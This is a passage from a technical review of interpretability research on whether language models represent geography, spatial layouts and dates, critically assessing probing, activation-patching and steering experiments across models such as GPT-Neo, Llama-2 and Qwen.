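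The most direct test in this task changed GPT-Neo's activations for Tokyo to encode the location of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as would be expected if the model used an internal map. But the changes were too small to change the classifier's answer from Japan.

This was the only one of the two tasks with a random control, and the changes in score depend on the direction of the edit. But the researchers trained the classifier themselves, and the language model never had to name a country. The result shows that later layers pass the edited location on in a form that a classifier can read. This is only slightly stronger evidence about the language model's own behaviour than decodability is.

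The second task tested that behaviour only in GPT-Neo. The prompt gave a city and its district, followed by "is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues took the activation at the last token of the city's name in layer 12, edited it for 80 steps, put it back and let the model predict the next token. They counted the prediction as correct if it matched the first token of the country's name.

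| Change after 80 steps | Towards the true location | Away from the true location |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
| Right country among top five predictions | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |
| Average score of the right country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

The edits away from the true location drove both accuracies almost to zero, so GPT-Neo must originally have got about half of the cities right and had the right country among its top five predictions for about 70 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the edits towards the true location helped so little because the model was already performing close to its best. This is hard to reconcile with its being wrong about half of the time. If its answer depended on the location that the probe reads, correcting that location should have fixed many of the errors, but the net gain was less than two cities in a thousand. Some errors may have had other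 causes, such as an unusual choice of words after "the country of", but the result still gives little support to the claim that GPT-Neo looks up countries on an internal map.

A better explanation for the asymmetry is that the two kinds of edit differ greatly in size. Suppose that a linear probe predicts one coordinate with weights $w$, that it minimises the squared error, and that $e_t$ is its error after $t$ steps. Then each step gives

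$$e_{t+1} = (1 \mp c)\, e_t, \qquad c = 2\eta \|w\|^2$$

with the minus sign for edits towards the true location. Those edits slow down as the error approaches zero. The edits in the other direction speed up, because each step makes the error larger and a larger error produces a larger next step. If $c$ is 0.05 and a city's latitude starts five degrees off, 80 steps towards the truth leave an error of 0.08 degrees. The same number of steps away leaves an error of about 250 degrees, which is impossible for a latitude. The activation has then moved about fifty times as far as in the first case. (The exact numbers differ for the other probes that Chen and colleagues trained.)

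Moving an activation so far outside its normal range might ruin the answer whatever the direction. The next-word task therefore needed a random edit of the same size as a control, but Chen and colleagues report none. They did repeat the edits towards the truth 100 times with different random seeds, and accuracy rose by an average of 0.0019 and top-five accuracy by 0.0033. These gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small, and the repeats don't test whether location in particular was responsible for the losses.

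The next-word result is therefore evidence that the edits damage the model, but it leaves open whether the damage is specific to location. Knowing which countries GPT-Neo named after the large edits would have helped. If the probe's reading for Tokyo had moved to Kazakhstan and the model had answered "Kazakhstan", that would have been a directed change. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes the edits as making the activations correspond more or less closely to the real layout of the world. That description is reasonable for small edits, but an activation moved entirely off the map may not represent any location.

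### Later attempts to change geographic answers

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have shifted a larger text model's representation of a place along map coordinates found by a probe and gotten the model to answer with the country at the new location. Several newer studies come close in some respects.

Much of the 2026 work on geography still reads activations without editing them. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) asked models with up to 8 billion parameters about the relative positions of UK electoral wards. Linear classifiers could read direction, distance and shared borders from the activations of most of the models, and generalised well to a region left out of the classifiers' training. The models' answers were much less reliable. A model could correctly answer that one ward lies east of another, then get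 the reversed question wrong. This mismatch is a reason to doubt that the relation the classifiers read controls the answer, though only an intervention could confirm that doubt.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested language models at the scale of neighbourhoods, where Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had done worst. Before any extra training, two of the three models gave descriptions of locations in Los Angeles and London that were less accurate than descriptions picked at random from the training data. They then fine-tuned the models to accept a location as a continuous vector instead of written coordinates. This improved the models' descriptions of areas left out of the training data, and probes and clustering suggested that their internal representations had become more spatially organised. These findings concern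 what a model can learn with a new kind of input, so they are not evidence about the maps that models acquire from text alone.

Some studies do intervene, but on something other than a place's position. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) studied the word "near" in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. In one prompt, a British town was "near the city of", where the text ended. Another prompt replaced "near" with a distance such as "two hundred miles from". For each of 249 towns, the researchers copied activations from the first prompt into the second and measured whether the next-word predictions became more like those for "near".

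Patching had the strongest effects in early layers, at the last token of the stated number, and the effects were generally larger for long distances than for short ones. De Sabbata and colleagues call these results preliminary. A change in the whole set of predictions shows that the patched activations matter, but it does not show that the model then named closer cities. The researchers attribute the effect in early layers to patching disrupting how the model processes the number, which would have little to do with geography.

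*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* also steers models towards particular cities. Its direction for Paris is the average activation for sentences about Paris minus the average for neutral sentences. In a story by Llama-3.1 8B, adding this direction at moderate strength changed a character's view from a garden to a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. At higher strength, the model kept repeating "Parisian". This steering makes the model write about Paris, which is different from making it treat another place as if it were located where Paris is.

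An example with images comes closer. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an edit to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that accepts pictures and text. The researchers started with a photograph of the Step Pyramid in Egypt and swapped in half of the location-related part of the activation from a picture of the Trevi Fountain. The model then described the picture as showing the Step Pyramid in Rome, Italy. The edit changed the location to that of the source but not the monument, as a directed change requires. However, this is only one example, and the location came from a picture.

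For text, the strongest evidence comes from *RAVEL*, the benchmark that tests whether one attribute can change without the others. Its experiments on Llama-2 7B, a model about five times the size of GPT-Neo, replace part of the activation at the last token of one city's name with the same part from another city's. If Tokyo's continent is successfully copied into Paris, the model should say that Paris is in Asia and still say that people there speak French. The table shows the best method's results on cities that were not in its training data.

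| Property swapped | Answer changed to the other city's value | Answers about other properties stayed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 69.2% | 92.1% |
| Country | 65.6% | 82.7% |
| Time zone | 62.4% | 92.9% |
| Latitude | 47.6% | 91.4% |
| Longitude | 46.0% | 93.1% |

These are directed changes, and they are much larger than any in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A swap produced the other city's country in about two thirds of cases and its latitude in nearly half. A damaged model would rarely produce that specific latitude by chance. The model's geographic answers clearly depend on information at the city's name. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses the tests for country, continent and language, also generally finds that methods can locate and separate these attributes.

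But the swaps don't show that the model uses a map. The method chose each part of the activation by training for swaps that change the model's answers, so these parts need not match the directions that a location probe reads. Every new value also came from a real city. The latitude part might hold a stored number unconnected to what lies north or south of the city, much as another part holds the name of a language.

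The third column of the table even gives some reason to doubt that the answers depend on a shared position. On a real map, moving a city from Paris's longitude to Tokyo's would also change its country and time zone. In these experiments, swapping longitude left most answers about other properties unchanged. The main exception was latitude, which the researchers could not separate from longitude. However, the method was trained to leave other answers alone, so it may have separated properties that the model normally computes together. A version without this requirement often changed the continent and time zone along with the target property.

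## Layouts described in a prompt

A prompt can describe an arrangement of objects that exists nowhere else, such as a cup to the left of a lamp, or a piece that starts in one corner of a grid and moves two squares up. Unlike the coordinates of a real city, these positions can't come from the model's weights. As in Othello, researchers can calculate what should follow if an edit moves an object. But the correct answer is often a word such as "left", which usually also appears in the description, so an edit can produce the right answer by making that word more likely, without changing the object's position in the model's representation.

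### Steering the answer to "left"

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues built sentences such as "The cup is above the table" from 61 household objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. They ran the sentences through the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the full stop. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly at all three layers they tested. This is unsurprising, because a probe could reach this score by detecting the relation word, which comes just before the second object in the same sentence.

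The probes give one direction per relation. The researchers analyzed these directions with principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three dimensions captured nearly all of the variation, and within them opposite relations pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. The vector for a combined relation such as "above and right" also lined up with the sum of the vectors for its two parts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.993 (1 means the same direction) in a two-dimensional projection.

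In the full activation space, however, the average similarity was only 0.395. Much of the neat geometry therefore appears only when all but two or three of the model's 3,072 dimensions are discarded. The phrase for a combined relation also contains the words for both of its parts, so a representation of the words alone might add up in the same way.

For the causal test, Tehenan and colleagues added a direction from this subspace to the residual stream at the final token, just before the model began its answer. They then asked where the object was and checked whether the reply contained the intended word. It did in 446 of 600 cases (74.3 percent). The rate was 100 percent for "above", "below" and "left", 79 percent for "right", 62 percent for "in front" and 5 percent for "behind".

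Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but that doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did worst. The two relations lie at opposite ends of one axis in the subspace. If later layers read positions from that axis, steering in either direction should work about equally well, unless the model strongly favours one answer by default. The gap between the two results therefore casts some doubt on the claim that the model uses the subspace in this way. The paper reports no control direction and no success rate without steering, so it is unclear how much of the 74.3 percent success rate is due to the spatial directions.

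### Moving an object or promoting a word

The place of the edit makes the result particularly hard to interpret. Before a model converts its output into probabilities, each word $t$ gets a score $u_t^\top h$, where $h$ is the final vector at the last token and $u_t$ is a fixed vector for that word. (This again leaves out a rescaling step.) Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector $\alpha v$ that researchers insert at the last token stays in the sum all the way to the output. The lead of "left" over "right" then changes by

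$$\alpha\,(u_{\text{left}} - u_{\text{right}})^\top v \;+\; \text{effects through later layers}$$

The first term involves no spatial reasoning. It is positive whenever $v$ points partly towards the output vector for "left" and away from the one for "right", which is quite possible for a direction learned from sentences that contain these words. Only the second term could reflect a model that uses a layout, and the success rate doesn't separate the two terms.

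Different questions would distinguish them. Suppose a prompt lists a lamp, a table and a cup from left to right, and an edit is meant to move the cup to the far left.

| Question | No edit | Cup moved | Word "left" promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the cup relative to the table? | right | left | left |
| Where is the table relative to the cup? | left | right | left |
| Where is the table relative to the lamp? | right | right | left |
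| Which object is furthest left? | lamp | cup | lamp |

Tehenan and colleagues' test resembles the top row, where both explanations predict the same answer. A better experiment would edit the activations at the cup's name but not at the answer position, and then ask the model all four questions. It would also repeat the edit with a random vector of the same length.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to this experiment in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, using models that accept pictures and text. They computed a vector for each cell of a 4 × 4 grid and added it at an object's name in a question about a photograph. Using these vectors to move one object away from another made the answer "far" more likely and "near" less likely. Moving an object between two others made the model more likely to agree that it was between them. An edit that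 only promoted the word "left" would have neither effect. Across 11 models, the edits reversed the preference between the correct answer and its opposite in a median of about 64 percent of cases, compared with 29.5 percent for random vectors of the same length. The result shows that the test can work, but it is only weak evidence about layouts described in text, because these models took the layout from an image.

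### Edits at the objects' names

*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) reports a similar test on three text-only models (Mistral-7B, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen3-8B). A typical prompt described a red circle, a blue square and a green triangle "arranged horizontally from left to right" and asked whether the square was to the left or right of the triangle. Other prompts listed the objects from right to left, so an object's position did not always match its place in the list.

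To find a vector for each position, the researchers took the activation at an object's name in the question and subtracted the average for that kind of object. They then averaged what remained over all objects in the same position, which gave a vector $m_p$ for position $p$. The edit exchanged the positions of the two objects in the question. For an object at position $p$ whose partner was at position $q$, it changed the activation at each token of the name to

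$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,(m_q - m_p)$$

At the best layer, 47.4 percent of Mistral-7B's preferred answers flipped to the ones the exchange implied, compared with 65.1 percent for Qwen3-8B and 46.4 percent for Mistral-Nemo. The flips were concentrated in the middle layers. Random directions of the same length, vectors with shuffled position labels and perpendicular directions all had much weaker effects.

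These rates are more impressive given how poorly some of the models do the task. Without any edit, Qwen3-8B answered 86 percent of the questions correctly and Mistral-Nemo 76 percent, but Mistral-7B answered only 45 percent correctly, worse than guessing between two options. When Song and colleagues swapped the objects in the description itself, Qwen3-8B answered both versions correctly in 68 percent of cases, Mistral-Nemo in 52 percent and Mistral-7B in 19 percent.

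The design also makes it unlikely that the added vectors simply promote a direction word. The vector added at one object's name is the exact reverse of the one added at the other's, so if each only promoted a direction word, the two effects would largely cancel. The model has to treat the object being located differently from the object it is compared with. It could still copy a direction word from the name of the object being located without comparing positions. Questions about distance, or about which object lies in the middle, would help to rule that out, but Song and colleagues asked only about left, right, above and below.

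They did show that the position information comes from the description. When they replaced the activations at the objects' names in the description with those from the exchanged layout, the readings at the names in the question shifted towards that layout. The answer flipped in 10 to 20 percent of cases, averaged over all layers. In late layers, patching had the most effect at the final token. That token seems to hold the answer by then, so it is a poor place to test whether a model uses a layout.

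### Relations, turns and moves

An, Yang and colleagues (2026) used three tasks that need several steps in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*. In the first, one prompt states that D is behind C, B is left of A, C is behind B and E is right of D, and asks where E is relative to A. (E is directly behind A, because the steps left and right cancel.) The second task gives a starting direction and a series of turns. The third gives starting coordinates and a series of operations, such as moves and reflections. The model answers with the letter of one of four options, labelled A to D, so making the word "left" more likely would not be enough to select the correct option.

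The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with English prompts. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Task | Accuracy | Best probe $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Combining relations | 49% | 0.37 |
| Following turns | 28% | about 0 |
| Following operations on coordinates | 62% | 0.40 |

In the coordinate task, An and colleagues replaced activations with those from a prompt that differed in one operation, such as a move right instead of left. The output shifted towards the result of the altered sequence, most strongly in layers 14 to 18. This is the study's best evidence that an intervention can move the output in a predicted direction, though they don't report how often the model chose the altered result. The replacement activations may also have carried over a bias towards a particular answer letter.

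The ablations used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Removing the top spatial features reduced accuracy by 29 percent in the task with turns and by 14.5 percent in the coordinate task. Removing non-spatial features had almost no effect.

The larger loss is less convincing. No model scored above 28 percent on the task with turns, so the loss must be relative, for example from 28 percent to about 20. A model that does no better than guessing has no spatial skill to lose, and the probes did not detect the direction it was facing. The ablation may instead have disturbed how the model picks a letter. The researchers also ranked features by their estimated influence on the output. Removing the highest-ranked features should lower accuracy more than removing others, whether or not they represent space, so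 the non-spatial features are a fair control only if they were about equally influential.

An and colleagues conclude that the models' spatial representations are fragmented and only weakly integrated into their final predictions. They found that the tasks shared 12 to 18 percent of their spatial features, that the probes' scores fell sharply in the final layers, and that patching those layers had little effect.

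The low accuracy is consistent with this conclusion, but the other evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each task, and two autoencoders can divide the same information into different features. Information about a position may also fade from the final layers because the model has already converted it into a letter. Replacing the complete vector at the final token after the last layer would always reproduce the other prompt's answer. Since late patches had little effect, the patches must have left out at least part of that vector, so they can't show that the model's decision ignores the layout.

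### One grid written in six ways

If a model has a general representation of a layout, it should form much the same one however the prompt describes that layout. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B guide an agent to a goal on a 5 × 5 grid. The prompts gave the same positions in six formats: two kinds of coordinates, two drawn grids and two prose descriptions. The model reached the goal in 66 percent of trials with its best coordinate format, but in only 30 percent with the best of the other four formats.

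Probes could predict the state of the grid from the activations in every format. Probes trained on one format mostly failed on the others, though they did less badly on formats of the same class, such as the two kinds of coordinates. In the last layer, only probes tested on the format they were trained on did significantly better than probes trained on shuffled data.

This suggests that most of what the probes read was specific to the format, but the way the probes were fitted may partly explain the result. Martorell used ordinary regression, with 4,096 activation values as inputs and at most a few hundred examples per format. Every probe fitted its training data perfectly, so some may have relied on accidental features of the wording when a shared representation was also available.

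The search for individual units gave more support for a shared representation. No unit marked the same cell of the grid in all six formats, but the activity of 448 units tracked the agent's horizontal position in every format, and 258 tracked its vertical position. Another 286 units predicted whether the chosen move would bring the agent closer to the goal, compared with 12 expected by chance.

Setting these 286 units to zero barely affected navigation. The model succeeded in 55 percent of trials, compared with 59 percent when intact, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 trials each. Silencing the position units left success at 62 percent. The model therefore doesn't need these units for this task, although other units may carry the same information. Martorell ran the ablations only with the best coordinate format, where the model can compare two pairs of numbers. A stronger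 test would copy the agent's position from a run with coordinates into a run with prose and check whether the next move changes to match.

### Grids that the model has to infer

A prompt can also convey a layout without describing it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed models only the sequence of words visited on a random walk. Words that were neighbours on the grid moved closer together in the models' activations. The prompt then gave examples of a rule, such as naming the word two steps below a given one, and asked for a new case. Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters got only about 40 percent right on a 4 × 4 grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some exceeded 75 percent, so those models could learn the rule itself. Lepori and colleagues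 call the representations inferred from the walk largely "inert".

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that whether models use the layout depends on the prompt. They tested three Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained, and added up to 32 solved examples to the prompt, which placed different words on the hidden grid. Accuracy rose with the examples, but probes could read the grid about equally well without them.

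The researchers then erased the directions that encoded the grid and, as a control, erased random directions of the same number and size. Erasing the grid directions reduced the probability of the correct answer more than erasing random ones did, and the difference was larger when the prompt included solved examples. They describe the models' use of the grid as greater with examples but still partial, and note that the examples also teach shortcuts, such as ruling out some of the candidate words. Erasing the grid shows only that losing it makes the models' answers worse. To show that changing the grid changes the answer in a predictable way, an edit would have to move a word to another cell and make the model name the word two steps from there.

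## When works and events happened

A date is a single number on an ordered scale, so it is easier to edit in a model's representations than a place on a map or an object's position in a layout. If an edit changes the represented release year of a song from 1975 to 1995, the model should give the later year. Several experiments have produced shifts of this kind, but most tested the edited model on only one type of question.

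### Dates in the activations

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the same kind of probe to dates as to places. They used the death years of 37,539 historical figures, the release dates of 31,321 songs, films and books, and the publication dates of 28,389 *New York Times* headlines. The table gives the $R^2$ of their linear probes on held-out examples.

| Examples | Period | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
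| Historical figures | 1000 BC to 2000 AD | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 1950 to 2020 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 2010 to 2020 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

For the largest model, nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones. Headlines were the hardest, but the probe did better when applied to the model's activations at the full stop after a headline, where the model may summarize the sentence.

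The objection about country labels also applies to dates, because a probe could build a timeline out of separate labels for each decade. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with whole centuries, decades or years left out. The 70B model's proximity error rose only slightly, from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures, from 0.105 to 0.122 for works and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. If the dates were spread evenly, a probe that put every left-out block in the middle of the timeline would have an error of about 0.375. So the objection is much weaker for dates than for places. Overlapping labels could still explain part of the result, since a song from the 1970s has a lot in common with songs from the decades on either side.

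The probes carried over less well between songs, films and books. Leaving out one of these types raised the error from 0.159 to 0.271. The predictions still put the left-out works in roughly the right order, which suggests that the probe mainly shifted all their dates by a constant amount.

### One neuron and the decade

Gurnee and Tegmark also found a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2 7B whose activity has a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model a prompt saying that a work "was written in 19", so that the next token had to be the digit for the decade. Then they fixed the neuron's activation at one value on every token and repeated this for a range of values. For a famous song, a film and a book, changing this value alone changed the predicted digit. As a control, they did the same with the first nine neurons in the layer.

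Pinning the neuron comes closer to a directed change than ablating space neurons, because the pinned value varies and the output is a date. But the test covers only three works, and the neuron is pinned at every token, including the last, where the model predicts the digit. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. If this vector happens to favour "9" over "6", raising the activity will produce a later decade without changing the model's representation of the song's date. The nine arbitrary neurons used as controls can't rule this out, since few neurons are likely to favour particular digits. A better control would be a neuron that affects digits equally strongly but doesn't track dates.

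Setting the same neuron to zero mostly damaged predictions of titles rather than years. Of the ten Wikipedia contexts where the loss rose most, seven required a token from the title of a song, album or cartoon, two required a digit of a year, and one required the start of a person's name. The largest increase was 1.082, which cuts the probability of the correct token to about a third of its previous value. For another time neuron, in layer 18, the largest increase was 2.254, and nine of the ten contexts required a token from a title, while none required a year.

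One explanation is that the model uses the date to choose among an artist's albums. The same neuron would then affect both the year and the title, which would be evidence of a shared variable. But the neurons may instead respond to writing about pop music, which would also correlate with release dates. Gurnee and Tegmark's lists can't distinguish between these explanations. Pinning the neuron to a later date and asking for the album would be a more informative test.

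### Why a date may lie on a curve

Storing dates along a curve that bends through several dimensions can let a later component pick out the 1980s with a single linear function of the activations. If the dates lay along a straight line, that function could rise or fall with the year but could not peak in the middle.

Suppose $z$ is the number of decades after 1985, and the model stores each date as the point $(z, z^2)$. A song from 1955 is at $(-3, 9)$, one from 1985 at $(0, 0)$ and one from 2015 at $(3, 9)$. Subtracting the second coordinate from 9 gives 0, 9 and 0, so this reading is highest for 1985. As on the map, pushing a point in a straight line can move it off the curve. Pushing the 1955 song three decades along the first coordinate puts it at $(0, 9)$, which does not represent any year.

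Modell's Manifold Probe, introduced in the section on places, can find such a curve. For dates, Modell fitted it on half of 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020, using the activations at the last token of each title. The fit starts with a function $f$ of the year, a weighted sum of many short, smooth curve segments, and alternates between two steps. The first fits a linear probe that predicts $f$ from the activations. The second keeps that probe fixed and adjusts $f$ to match its predictions. Under mild conditions, repeating these steps finds the best possible function.

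With $\bar h$ as the average activation, the direction that goes with each function $f_k$ is

$$u_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_k(z_i)\,(h_i - \bar h)$$

As before, the functions and directions together give a point $\hat\phi(z)$, here on the curve for the year $z$.

In Llama-2 7B, the function that the probe predicted best was almost the year itself, so an ordinary linear probe finds the main trend. The other functions add curvature to that trend. When Modell rotated the first five functions in the same way as the map functions, they roughly separated the decades, with $R^2$ values between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out works.

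### Steering along the curve

For the causal test, Modell picked 1,400 works that the probe had not seen, 200 from each decade. He gave the model a prompt about each work's release date and edited the activation at the last token of the title:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\hat\phi(z), \qquad \alpha = 100$$

He did this separately in each of the 32 layers, each with its own curve in three dimensions, using 70 target years between 1950 and 2020. An edit's score was the probability that the model's answer fell within two years of the target. An unedited model that dated every work with certainty would still average about 7 percent, because roughly five of the 70 targets lie within two years of any given answer.

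The edits worked best in layer 8 or 14, depending on when the work came out. Their effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone from layer 20 onwards. How well they worked also depended heavily on the target year. The edits hardly reduced the probability that the model would answer with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

Modell gives the success rates only as curves and describes the edits as having "some success". A second plot shows the probability of each answer for each target. High values lie along the diagonal, where answer and target agree, but the colour scale stops at 0.1, so the plot doesn't show that the target year was usually the most likely answer.

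The experiment's only control is the unedited run; it doesn't test a random vector of the same length. This matters less than it did for the steering towards "left", because the 70 targets partly serve as controls for one another. The answers shift towards the year that each vector represents, whereas vectors for 1960 and 2000 would have similar effects if any large disturbance could produce the shift. A vector added at the title also can't promote a year directly, as one at the final token can, because it reaches the answer only if later layers carry it there. The loss of effect after layer 15 is consistent with this, since by then the model has probably already moved the date to later tokens.

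The strength of the edit is a bigger problem. The regression that produces $u_k$ already scales $\hat\phi(z)$ to the average shift that goes with a real date. On the scale of the paper's formulas, multiplying it by 100 moves the activation a hundred times too far. The edited activation lies in the direction of the right point on the curve but far from the curve, so the experiment loses the main advantage of having found the curve. Modell also doesn't compare the curve with a straight push along a year direction.

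Such a large vector may also overwhelm the rest of the activation, including the information that identifies the song. The model could still answer with a year, because the prompt calls for one. To show that the edit changed only the date, Modell would have had to ask the model for the artist too. The experiment is good evidence that information added at a title can set the year in the answer, but much weaker evidence that Llama-2 normally reads the year from this curve.

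### Birth years and other numbers

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used smaller pushes along straight lines. They studied birth years, death years, populations, elevations and coordinates, with 1,000 well-known people or places for each property. Instead of the true values, they trained their probes to predict the model's own answers. Their method, partial least squares, looks for the direction along which the activations vary most closely with those answers:

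$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \operatorname{Cov}(Xw,\, y)$$

Each row of $X$ is the activation at one name, and $y$ holds the answers. After finding the first direction, the method repeats the search on what that direction leaves unexplained. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions were enough to predict birth years with an $R^2$ of 0.91.

Heinzerling and Inui then pushed the activations along one direction at a time, in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the end of the name. They chose the strengths to match the range of values that real names produce. The table shows the model's answers when they asked for the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902.

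| Strength of the push | Along direction 1 | Along direction 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

Positive pushes give later years and negative pushes give earlier ones. Direction 1 is the most closely correlated with the answers, but direction 5 gives a more orderly sequence of years. The answers jump and plateau along both directions, and answers about other properties can jump much further. Without an edit, the model put the population of Zittau, a small German town, at 40,000. The smallest positive push raised this to 10 million, and strong pushes raised it to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth.

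The researchers scored each property by rank correlation, which is 1 if stronger pushes always give higher answers and 0 if there is no consistent order. Across 100 new names per property, the average was 0.84 for birth years and 0.82 for death years in Llama 2 13B, but only 0.55 for longitude. These scores show that the answers move in the right direction, but the pushes had no target, so the experiment didn't test whether an answer can be moved to a chosen year.

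The side effects were large. Birth-year pushes also moved answers about when people started work (0.84) and when they died (0.66). A consistent model should make some of these changes, because a person born in 1968 can't have died in 1950. But the same pushes also moved answers about latitude (0.56) and elevation (0.42), which are unrelated to birth years. Pushing along the population direction had a more orderly effect on birth years (0.76) than on populations (0.65).

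Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the 7B model has a general representation of small and large numbers, which it turns into years or metres depending on the question, while the 13B model also has more specific ones. In their text, they report an average effect on the intended property of 0.65 for the smaller model and 0.85 for the larger, but the nine values in their chart for the larger model average only 0.74. Side effects average 0.53 and 0.58, so the effect on the intended property is larger by about 0.13 in the smaller model and 0.16 in the larger. These differences are weak evidence that the larger model separates birth years from other numbers.

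The results support the claim that some numerical information at a name influences the answer. They are less convincing evidence that the model represents dates specifically. If a push towards "more" raises birth years, populations and elevations alike, the model may only be adjusting the size of the number it is about to give.

### Comparing two birth years

Yes-or-no questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" help here, because an intervention can't change the answer just by making the model output a larger number. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) fitted partial least squares to the activations at the names in such questions. They then shifted the activation at the second name along the first direction from that fit and counted how often the answer changed.

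In Llama 3 8B, editing along the learned direction changed more answers than editing along a random one, for both birth and death years. The effect occurred in roughly the first half of the layers and then disappeared. In Mistral 7B, it peaked around layer 11 and was gone by layer 16, much as in Modell's experiment. The gap between the learned and random directions was smaller for latitude. Llama answered only 56 percent of the latitude questions correctly, so it may have had little ability to answer them that an edit could affect.

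However, El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer as a success, although making Messi younger should turn "no" into "yes" and never the reverse. A score that counts changes in both directions can't distinguish a directed change from specific damage. They also found the direction using comparison questions, so they didn't test whether one edit changes both the year the model states and the comparison it makes, which would support a shared variable.

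### Attention heads and the year in a question

A prompt can also contain a date, as in "In 2009, the president of South Korea was". The model has to use the year to choose among several facts about the same country. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for the components that do this. Each layer's attention consists of several *heads*, which move information between tokens independently. The researchers estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the right answer, and searched for heads that mattered for facts that change over time but not for lasting ones, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh.

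They found two such "temporal heads" in the chat version of Llama-2 7B and one each in Qwen1.5 7B and Phi-3-mini. The heads also contributed, though less strongly, when the prompt used "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" instead of "In 2004", so they don't depend on the digits alone.

Setting the heads to zero lowered the average probability of the correct answer for facts that change over time, but had almost no effect on answers about lasting facts or general knowledge.

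| Model | Changing facts, before | Changing facts, after | Lasting facts, before | Lasting facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 29.7% | 25.6% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4% | 19.8% | 62.7% | 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% | 26.0% | 59.8% | 60.6% |

Phi-3's drop looks the largest, but almost all of it comes from one of the seven categories, national defence budgets. The probability of the correct answer fell from 73.7 to 11.5 percent in that category, while the average for the other six fell only from 29.1 to 28.4 percent. In Llama-2, nearly half of the total drop comes from questions about the highest-grossing film of a year. The fall for presidents, from 80.7 to 75.6 percent, is more typical. Without these heads, the model therefore keeps most of its ability to match a fact to a year. The comparison with lasting facts shows that the damage is fairly specific, but it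 doesn't show that removing other heads would have done less harm.

Park and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers. They averaged a head's activity over prompts about one year, such as the one about South Korea in 2009, and added the average to the model's activity on a prompt it had answered incorrectly about the same year. In their example, this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was Russia's president in 2009. They tried this with every head in the model, and one of the two temporal heads succeeded most often.

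The South Korean prompts contain nothing about Medvedev, so the head seems to carry the year rather than the answer. But the edit strengthens a year that the prompt already states. A stricter test would insert activity from prompts about 2003 into a question about 2009 and check whether the model names the president from 2003.

### Writing like an earlier century

Steering can also change the period that a model writes in, which is different from changing the date it gives for a work or event. If an edit moves "Bohemian Rhapsody" from 1975 to 1955, the model should output "1955" and still write in modern English. An edit that moves the writing to the seventeenth century should bring in words like "thou" and remove knowledge of rock music, but it should not make the model date the song to 1655.

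In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered models to write in the language of different historical periods. They divided English and Chinese into four periods, Old, Middle, Early Modern and Modern, and instructed models to write as if they lived in each one. For each earlier period, they computed a steering vector by subtracting the modern period's average activation from that period's average. In their main method, they combined these vectors with average activations from real historical texts and fitted a smooth curve through the results, which let them also steer towards times between two periods. The added vector was 5 to 15 percent as long as the activation it changed.

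When Qwen2.5-14B was asked how to live a good life, the Early Modern English vector led it to write "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". The vectors also made the model better at predicting real texts from the matching period. These results show that the vectors control language and style, but they would be the same if the model only knew several kinds of old writing and had no representation of dates.

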